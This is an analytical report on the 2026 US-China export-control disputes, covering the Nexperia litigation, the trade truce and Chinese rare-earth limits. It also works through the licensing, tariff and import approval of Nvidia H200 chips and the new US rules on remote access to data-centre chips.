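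In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of Nexperia, citing a badly handled conflict of interest and signs that managers had changed strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached (Just Auto, *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*). Nexperia has since sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026), and Wingtech has sued Nexperia for 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026).

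Chinese and Dutch courts are now giving contradictory orders. On 2 November 2026, a court in Dongguan issued a ruling that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling assets. Nine days later, the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to use the ruling for that purpose and ordered it to withdraw two of its claims in China, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and maintains that the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China.

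The Amsterdam court also let the officials it had appointed to oversee Nexperia look for investors. Wingtech says the officials' preferred plan would leave Wingtech with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company, and Nexperia's interim chief executive has said the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

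Export controls still affect these decisions even though BIS has suspended the affiliates rule. The officials argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia, partly because of export controls in several major countries. If Wingtech kept less than half of the non-Chinese business, its stake alone wouldn't bring that business under the rule. An investor who expects the rule to return therefore has a reason to insist on a majority.

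### What is still in force

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, two months past its original end. He discussed it along with China's purchases of American soybeans, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

Both governments then extended their suspensions. The American extension appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and the Chinese one in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, China also extended its separate suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

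| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | 2024 | In force |
| Chinese ban on most gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US restriction on chip-design software | Shortly before the June 2025 talks | Withdrawn |
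| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth rules, including those for foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The truce restored the position of early September 2025, so restrictions introduced earlier that year stayed in place. China can still slow its exports of seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, by taking longer to process licences, and it doesn't need to announce that it is doing so.

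Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not agreed to extend the truce again. He wanted China to ship more rare earths, and ship them faster, before the United States would consider an extension, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

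### China's controls on Japan

The truce doesn't protect American allies. In January 2026, China restricted dual-use exports to Japan during a diplomatic dispute. *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026) reports that China didn't specify which goods the restrictions covered, so Japanese companies had to guess.

CSIS estimates from public data that Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% in the first two months, and that rare-earth shipments fell by 78%. Shipments can vary a lot over such a short period when buyers build up stocks or exporters wait for paperwork, but the disruption continued. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports later trade data showing that exports of several minerals had stalled, mainly ones connected with the defence industry.

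In June, China also barred dual-use exports to 20 more Japanese organisations, including military research centres, and put another 20 on a watch list because it couldn't verify how they would use the goods, according to *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026).

These controls could affect chip production well outside Japan. Japanese companies make wafers and chipmaking tools, and they also process Chinese rare earths and specialty metals that American chip, car and defence companies use. China could therefore reduce supplies to American industry without breaking its truce with the United States. CSIS expects significant effects on American supply chains if the disruption lasts.

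### Security measures or bargaining chips?

Both governments give security reasons for their controls. China said its April 2025 licensing protected national security and fulfilled its non-proliferation obligations, according to CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025). It defended the October rules as normal international practice for dual-use goods. It says its controls on Japan are meant to prevent "remilitarization" and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

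The United States has long argued that advanced chips and the tools to make them would help China's military, so it has a security reason to restrict design software. The affiliates rule closed an obvious gap in the Entity List. But ethane is widely available and has no close link to weapons, and Just Security concludes that American negotiators restricted it to gain leverage. CSIS goes further and describes both sides' measures that spring as "merely bargaining chips".

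One way to test this charge is to look at why governments remove controls. In CSIS's account, the United States used to relax export controls only when the threat or the technology changed. Neither changed much in the few weeks before it allowed design-software exports again. The BIS notice extending the suspension of the affiliates rule gives no reason for the extension, such as a finding that listed companies have stopped buying through subsidiaries. China is more open about the connection to trade talks. When it extended a suspension of controls on 16 American organisations in November 2026, its commerce ministry said it was implementing the results of such talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

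The truce is good evidence that both governments bargain with these controls, but it doesn't prove that their security reasons are false. Missiles need rare-earth magnets, so an American official could reasonably accept some risk from Chinese subsidiaries in return for a steadier supply. But the truce also covers soybean sales, and the official would find it harder to justify taking that risk to sell soybeans.

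The controls China has kept fit its security argument somewhat better. It suspended its general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States but kept its ban on supplying the American military. The April licensing is harder to interpret. China may have kept it because the seven metals have military uses, or because that control had given China the most leverage.

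## What happened when the United States and China both regulated the Nvidia H200?

The United States and China both regulated sales of the Nvidia H200 to China, whereas in the trade dispute of 2025 each had mostly restricted its own exports to the other. Nvidia needed an American licence to send the chip to China, its customers needed Chinese permission to import it, and US customs charged a 25% duty on it en route.

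The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it is useful for training AI models because Chinese chips can't yet match it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States barred its export to China until December 2025, when President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". BIS released a new licence rule on 13 January 2026, and Trump imposed a tariff on certain chips the next day. Both took effect on 15 January.

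### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

TPP is the measure of chip speed in US export rules:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation.

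Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting operations of a different bit length.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, but only half that speed counts toward its TPP. A footnote in an earlier datasheet, Nvidia (2023), explains that the advertised speed assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. The legal definition of TPP, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), counts only dense calculations, which don't use this shortcut. Using the advertised speed would give a TPP of 31,664, well over the limit. For the MI325X, the other chip that BIS names as an example, AMD publishes the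 dense figure.

| | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Limit in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 2,614.9 trillion | None |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | Below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s | Below 6,500 GB/s |

The MI325X clears the TPP limit by only 0.4%, so BIS probably chose the number to fit that chip.

Both chips still need a licence. Under the 2023 rules, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls, and the H200 has more than three times that. The January rule replaced BIS's presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications from exporters that meet a set of conditions.

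### What the conditions are for

| Condition | Aim |
|---|---|
| Sales to China don't delay existing or new orders from US customers | Supply for American companies |
| Production for China doesn't take foundry capacity needed for US customers' chips | Supply for American companies |
| Exports to China and Macau stay at or below half of US shipments of the same chip | An American lead in computing power |
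| The buyer is not a military user, screens its own customers, and names remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places | No military or other prohibited use |
| The exporter describes the buyer's physical security | Protection of the chips |
| An independent US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before export | Proof that the chips are no faster than the licence allows |

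Taken literally, the two supply conditions would be almost impossible to meet while TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked, because any chip made for China uses capacity that could have served an American customer. BIS lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account, which gives the agency some room for judgement. Exporters certify their own compliance and supply supporting data, which BIS can check.

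BIS calculates the 50% cap from the combined TPP of all units since the chip's launch. Suppose US customers have received 1 million H200s for use in the United States, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion. Exports to China can then reach 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 chips. If Nvidia has already exported 450,000, its next licence can cover only 50,000. If US customers then receive another 200,000, the cap rises by 100,000.

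The cap is a rough way to preserve an American lead, because it applies to one chip model at a time, regardless of the total computing power in each country. When American companies move on to newer chips, the H200 cap stops rising but doesn't fall. The cap does work well against Nvidia's old tactic of designing weaker chips for China, such as the H20, because a chip with no American customers has a cap of zero.

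Many in Congress opposed the policy from the start. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that members and expert witnesses were overwhelmingly sceptical at a House hearing on 14 January. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that private Chinese companies buy chips for work that ends up helping China's military. The licence conditions only partly address this concern, since they depend heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter about the buyer's customers. Mast had already introduced a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, that would require 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS could issue such a licence.

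### From a laboratory test to an import duty

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the shortest route to a Chinese customer doesn't pass through the United States. But BIS requires the laboratory test to take place in US customs territory, and only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. An exporter that wants a licence therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first.

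The chips then become subject to a 25% tariff under the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Trump issued this proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers certain advanced chips but exempts those going to US data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, or the public sector. A chip that enters the US for a test and then leaves for China doesn't fit any of these exemptions.

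Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Exporters also can't avoid the duty by testing the chips in a foreign trade zone, where companies can handle imports before paying duty. The licence rule requires the test to happen inside customs territory, and these zones legally lie outside it.

Suppose Nvidia imports 100,000 H200s with a declared value of $20,000 each. The duty on the $2 billion shipment is $500 million, or $5,000 a chip. If Nvidia sells the chips for $25,000 each, the duty comes to 20% of the sale price. The US government gets the promised 25% of sales only if the declared value equals the price the Chinese customer pays.

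National Law Review points out that the duty also applies when the chip enters the United States for consumption, which can be well before China decides whether to let the chip in. If China refuses, Nvidia has lost $5,000 on a chip it can't deliver.

### Did the government link the two measures?

Neither text mentions the other measure, and the proclamation doesn't mention China, so lawyers had to infer the connection. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes that the tariff "appears to implement" Trump's December announcement, and Mayer Brown says the tariff "essentially implements" the announcement. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) is more careful, noting that the proclamation makes no explicit connection and that a tariff designed for this purpose would be a novel use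 of Section 232.

The inference is well supported, mainly because the tariff covers so little. It applies only to chips in two narrow bands:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s.
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H200 falls in the first band and the MI325X in the second. The White House fact sheet names both chips. The exemptions cover most American uses, so the tax applies mainly to chips that will be re-exported. The 25% rate also matches Trump's announcement.

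The bands are so narrow that the tariff may not cover some chips eligible for a licence. The H200 NVL, a lower-power version of the H200, has a TPP of about 13,400 on Nvidia's published figures, just below the first band. Customs might still tax it, because the legal definition uses the highest speed a manufacturer claims for a circuit, and officials could treat both versions as the same circuit.

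The government had a good reason to take this indirect route. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and RegFollower notes that Trump's earlier talk of taking a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue had raised constitutional concerns among legal experts. An import duty avoids the most obvious form of that problem, but it fits the proclamation's reasoning poorly. Trump justifies the tariff by arguing that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, and a chip that enters the country only for testing does not increase that dependence.

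### China's import approvals

China could still refuse the chips after the United States had approved them. In January 2026, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s for a time, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Mayer Brown.

By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But each purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which allowed hardly any.

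China relaxed its position in July. Officials told leading AI companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. AsiaOne reports that the government wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

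This policy was a compromise between two Chinese aims. AI developers want the best chips available, while Chinese chipmakers need sales to fund better designs. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. Limiting H200s to training would help developers where they most needed it and leave much of the remaining market to domestic chips.

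Deliveries began slowly. On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the number of H200s shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the following weeks, and by November several large internet companies had received about that many.

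| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences | Up to 100,000 for each of about ten companies |
| Chinese approvals expected in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| Deliveries to mainland companies by November | About 10,000 to each of several companies |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |

Most of these numbers come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and China has not published a quota. The numbers could be somewhat inaccurate without changing the overall conclusion, because the gap between what the United States allowed and what reached the mainland is so large.

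Chips piled up in Hong Kong partly because the United States and China classify the city differently. BIS treats it as part of China, so an exporter needs the same kind of licence for either destination. Chinese customs treats it as a separate territory, so a chip can pass every American check and reach Hong Kong before it has to clear Chinese customs. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Each H200 can draw 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

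### Prices and substitutes

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia hardware. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips. The total overstates spending on chips because some projects existed only as plans and the figure includes buildings and power systems. But the review shows demand from universities and local governments as well as large technology companies.

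Prices rose because so few chips were coming in legally. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. The same article gives a firmer figure from a university's procurement record of 21 October, which lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (just over $60,000) each. The quoted server works out at 750,000 yuan per chip, though that price includes the rest of the machine.

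Buyers also turned to a weaker chip. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list price, or nearly $12,000 a card.

The 2023 rules exempt chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. If the RTX Pro 5500 qualifies for this exemption and comes close to the limit, the 3 million ordered would have a combined TPP of up to 14.4 billion, roughly as much as 900,000 H200s. They would be considerably less useful than that many H200s for training large models, since training needs fast memory and fast connections between chips, neither of which TPP measures. They could still run a great many finished models, though Nvidia may not deliver all the chips ordered.

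### Who got what they wanted?

The case fits the prediction that the stricter of two governments determines how many chips get through. The United States was stricter until December 2025. China then became the stricter of the two, and most of the licences that BIS had granted went unused. Chinese industrial policy therefore gave Americans who wanted to keep H200s out of China much of what they wanted, but China could change this at any time by approving more imports.

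The US licensing process might not have restrained sales nearly as much. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If that is right, the conditions in the January rule offered less protection than their number suggests, because the officials who had to check them were under pressure from Kessler, who wanted the sales to go ahead.

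Revenue from the duty is harder to judge. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the declared value equalled the sale price, the duty on those sales was about $600 million. The total could be much higher, because an importer owes the duty whether or not it finds a buyer. The reports don't establish whether the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong passed through the United States, but if they all did, at $20,000 each, Nvidia would owe $3 billion on them.

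The United States appeared to have one instrument for each aim, as Tinbergen's rule requires: a licence cap for security and a duty for revenue. But the two were never independent, because the revenue depends on how many chips are shipped. China had the final say over that number. China imposed no matching charge, so the case doesn't test the theory of stacked charges. Its limit on imports did create a large profit for anyone who already had the chips. If the quoted server price is realistic, a seller could make about 4 million yuan (over $500,000) more on a server than a year earlier, while the duty on eight chips priced at $20,000 each is only $40,000. Neither government collects most of that profit.

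The American aim of protecting domestic supply probably suffered. Making 600,000 chips that then sat in warehouses took scarce foundry capacity and high-bandwidth memory that American companies could have used. The licence conditions were supposed to keep that capacity available to them. Nvidia may have made some of the chips before the rule existed, so the stockpile doesn't prove that Nvidia broke any promise to BIS. But it shows that a condition about production can fail when nobody knows whether the other government will accept the product.

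China protected its chipmakers from competition with the H200, but this seriously hurt its AI developers, and the protection was incomplete. The orders for RTX Pro 5500 cards suggest that some buyers who couldn't get H200s chose a weaker Nvidia product over a Chinese one. Those cards probably compete with domestic chips for inference, the market China wanted to reserve for its own chipmakers. Smaller buyers may have been hurt most, since the known approvals went to large internet companies and everyone else was left with the unofficial market.

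Nvidia eventually stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. Kress announced the halt on the same call, a week after Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. The timing fits the theory's prediction that companies caught between contradictory rules will leave a market before governments reconcile them. But Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market. He could equally have meant China's import limits or growing American scrutiny of how Nvidia's chips reach China.

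## Who controls chips once they are in a data centre?

Remote access lets a company train a model over a network on chips it doesn't possess, usually ones it rents from a data centre. A developer in Shanghai can send its data to a thousand processors in Malaysia and download the finished model a few months later. China's import approvals don't apply because no hardware enters the country, and until recently the United States didn't require a licence for the rental either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy restricted chips.

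Several other organisations have some power over the data centre in Malaysia. Customs officers can check what enters and leaves, the electricity company can refuse a connection, and the cloud company can close a customer's account. But each sees only part of what happens there.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export law developed around shipments of goods and transfers of software and technical knowledge. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power "would not be the 'exporter'" if its customer sent the results abroad, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. In 2014 BIS added that letting customers use software online isn't an export of the software if they don't download it.

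Online software companies relied on these opinions, which BIS wrote long before anyone trained large language models. When BIS began to restrict AI chips in 2022, Chinese companies could generally still rent the same chips in the United States and many other countries.

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March the bill was waiting in a Senate committee. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access, though BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover. Dave McCormick, one of its Senate sponsors, said BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access under existing law.

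### Rules based on the buyer's headquarters

BIS partly closed the gap in October 2023, with the same rules that defined total processing performance (TPP). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The embargoed countries, which include China, make up Country Group D:5.

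This stopped a Chinese company from buying chips through its subsidiary in Singapore, but an independent Singaporean company could still buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on the total computing power most other countries could import. The basic limit was 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. This would have restricted remote access indirectly, by limiting how many chips data centres could obtain and rent out. The rule also controlled exports of some models' weights.

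Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

After the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, companies asked BIS whether the 2023 headquarters requirement still existed, because the rule had moved it to another part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS had never meant to drop the requirement, but exporters had some reason to doubt it for about a year, until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still existed.

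### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order required agencies to change the term.

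The rule applies to data centres "wherever located" if they supply enough computing power to companies from Macau or countries under US arms embargoes. A data centre in Finland with a large Chinese customer can therefore need a licence. Press accounts differ on which data centres are covered, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres in the embargoed countries.

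BIS requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a chip when the supplier knows that a data centre will use it to serve such customers, but it still doesn't license the rental itself. The licence requirement also applies if the data centre changes its customers later. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million TPP, either at one data centre or across sites that share work as a single network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the threshold when it uses 758 H200s for these customers, or about 95 eight-chip servers.

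Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H200s to serve local banks. It doesn't need a licence under the remote access rule. A year later a Chinese developer asks to rent 1,000 of them, which have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The Japanese company now needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with BIS. If the developer rents only 700, with a combined TPP of 11.1 million, the company doesn't need a licence.

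This threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H200s perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. They could still run finished models for many users, which BIS also wants to restrict.

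A customer might avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centres. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all 3,500 chips, but each site could still run a finished model on its own to answer users' questions. If customers did this on a large scale, the rule would work better against training than against running finished models.

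The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. But customers can switch the same processors from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, so someone has to check how customers use them.

Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that buys new chips every year, but less so to one content with the chips it has.

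The legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS relied on its existing authority under the 2018 export control law, although supporters of the remote access bill had argued that it needed more authority. Attaching the requirement to the movement of chips probably helps, because BIS clearly has the power to regulate that movement. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule greatly narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but doesn't entirely remove it. One likely gap is data centres inside the United States, because an American company that buys chips at home and rents them to a foreign customer hasn't exported any hardware.

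Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers were lawful. A company that followed BIS's published opinions could now face questions about those deals.

### Five countries and one exemption

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted to buyers or places they weren't licensed for. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

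Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence for their data centres in the five countries, provided that the supplier reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. The exemption gives BIS regular information, but it also favours American cloud companies. Microsoft, for example, can expand in Malaysia without a licence that its Malaysian competitors need. BIS says it introduced the five-country requirement because of diversion, but the effect on competition resembles that of an industrial policy.

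BIS threatens governments as well as companies. It will consider import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower export-control status for countries that "tolerate evasion". A country could therefore lose some access to the American market because one of its data centres had a hidden Chinese customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes its own rules, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury and the National Security Council have their own expertise, but BIS will have to explain and enforce the details.

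Congress has been discussing the cloud gap since at least 2024. American officials have also suspected Megaspeed, a cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

### Megaspeed and the law of the host country

Megaspeed, a company incorporated in Singapore, reportedly agreed to deals worth about $12 billion for Nvidia's chips. The US Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But American investigators can't search an office in Singapore without local permission.

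Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation in February 2025, which instead concerned false declarations about the purchase of servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs states in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but it does object to companies that use fraud to get round them. Singapore can therefore prosecute a buyer that lies to a supplier about where servers are going, while a buyer that tells the truth and sends them to China may have broken only American law.

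The two governments worked together at least once. In June 2025, American officials checked Megaspeed in person alongside local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* (2026) cites anonymous sources who say that Singapore kept Huang's passport for eight months and asked the United States to help with its investigation, but received little assistance. The two governments may describe their cooperation differently.

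Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning. The Straits Times reports that investigations continue. Diversion alone doesn't necessarily break Singaporean law, so the police finding isn't good evidence that no chips reached China. The American investigation doesn't prove that any did.

In theory, a second inspector with its own source of information should find violations the first missed. Singapore could compel a local company to hand over records, while the United States could ask Nvidia what it had sold. Combining the two sets of records might have shown whether any chips were missing. If CBS's sources are right, the investigators had independent information but used it poorly.

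Investigations have since widened. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight processors each, the servers would hold more than 7,300 chips. The company at the centre of the controversy has announced an audit of its restricted processors, which could help show how many are still where they should be.

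In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Malaysia can now check chips leaving the country, in addition to the checks the United States can make on chips going there. But the Malaysian permit doesn't apply to chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre and that a customer in China uses remotely.

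### What electricity and planning officials know

A large data centre also needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Officials who decide on these can delay or stop a project even if they have no power over chips. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019, largely because of their energy use, and reopened the process on a small scale in 2022. Much of the demand moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, so Singapore's energy policy helped determine where another country's customs officers would have to look for chips.

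In the United States, the cost of new power lines has become a political issue. Compute Forecast's *BAAJA Signed* (2026) reports that a new permitting law makes data centres cover their grid costs. Such charges could discourage some projects, but they affect Chinese and American customers equally.

Electricity records could help an export control officer spot smuggled chips, because a site draws less power when chips are missing. Suppose a company claims to be running 10,000 H200s at 700 watts each. The chips alone should draw about 7 megawatts under full load. If the site never draws more than 2 megawatts, the officer has good reason to ask where the rest of the chips are. The low power use wouldn't prove diversion, because the company might have left those chips switched off.

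In the EU, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use to a European database. The public sees combined figures, while those for each site stay confidential. This protects commercial secrets, but it also means that a regulator with relevant evidence can't simply pass it to another.

| Authority | What it can learn about a site | Limits on sharing |
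|---|---|---|
| BIS | Chip deliveries, buyers' owners, and customers named in licence applications | US law generally keeps licence information confidential, with exceptions |
| Host country's customs and police | Import and export declarations, invoices, false statements | Evidence for a foreign prosecution usually requires a formal request |
| Electricity and planning authorities | Location, power supply, cooling and water use | Planning files are often public, but electricity records usually aren't |
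| Cloud company | Customers, number of chips rented, hours of use | Contracts and privacy law restrict voluntary disclosure |

Only the cloud company routinely knows who is using the chips.

### The cloud company as an intermediary

Governments already make banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could do something similar for AI, and divides the work into four roles.

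As a securer, a cloud company protects its customers' models and its own equipment from theft. As a record keeper, it records how much computing power each customer rented, and officials can request this information later. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their activities match what they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or ends access when a customer breaks the rules.

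The November rule relies heavily on the last three. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and must know when those customers' combined use passes 12 million TPP. The January 2026 conditions for H200 licences also required buyers to screen remote users, but covered far fewer transactions. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs.

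Ownership checks are the weakest part of this arrangement. A Chinese developer can set up a company in Dubai with a local director, and that company can rent from a reseller in Malaysia. The data centre's operator might know about only the reseller. The rule covers indirect access, so renting this way could still be illegal, but a licence requirement that depends on "knowledge" is hard to enforce against a supplier that has been deceived.

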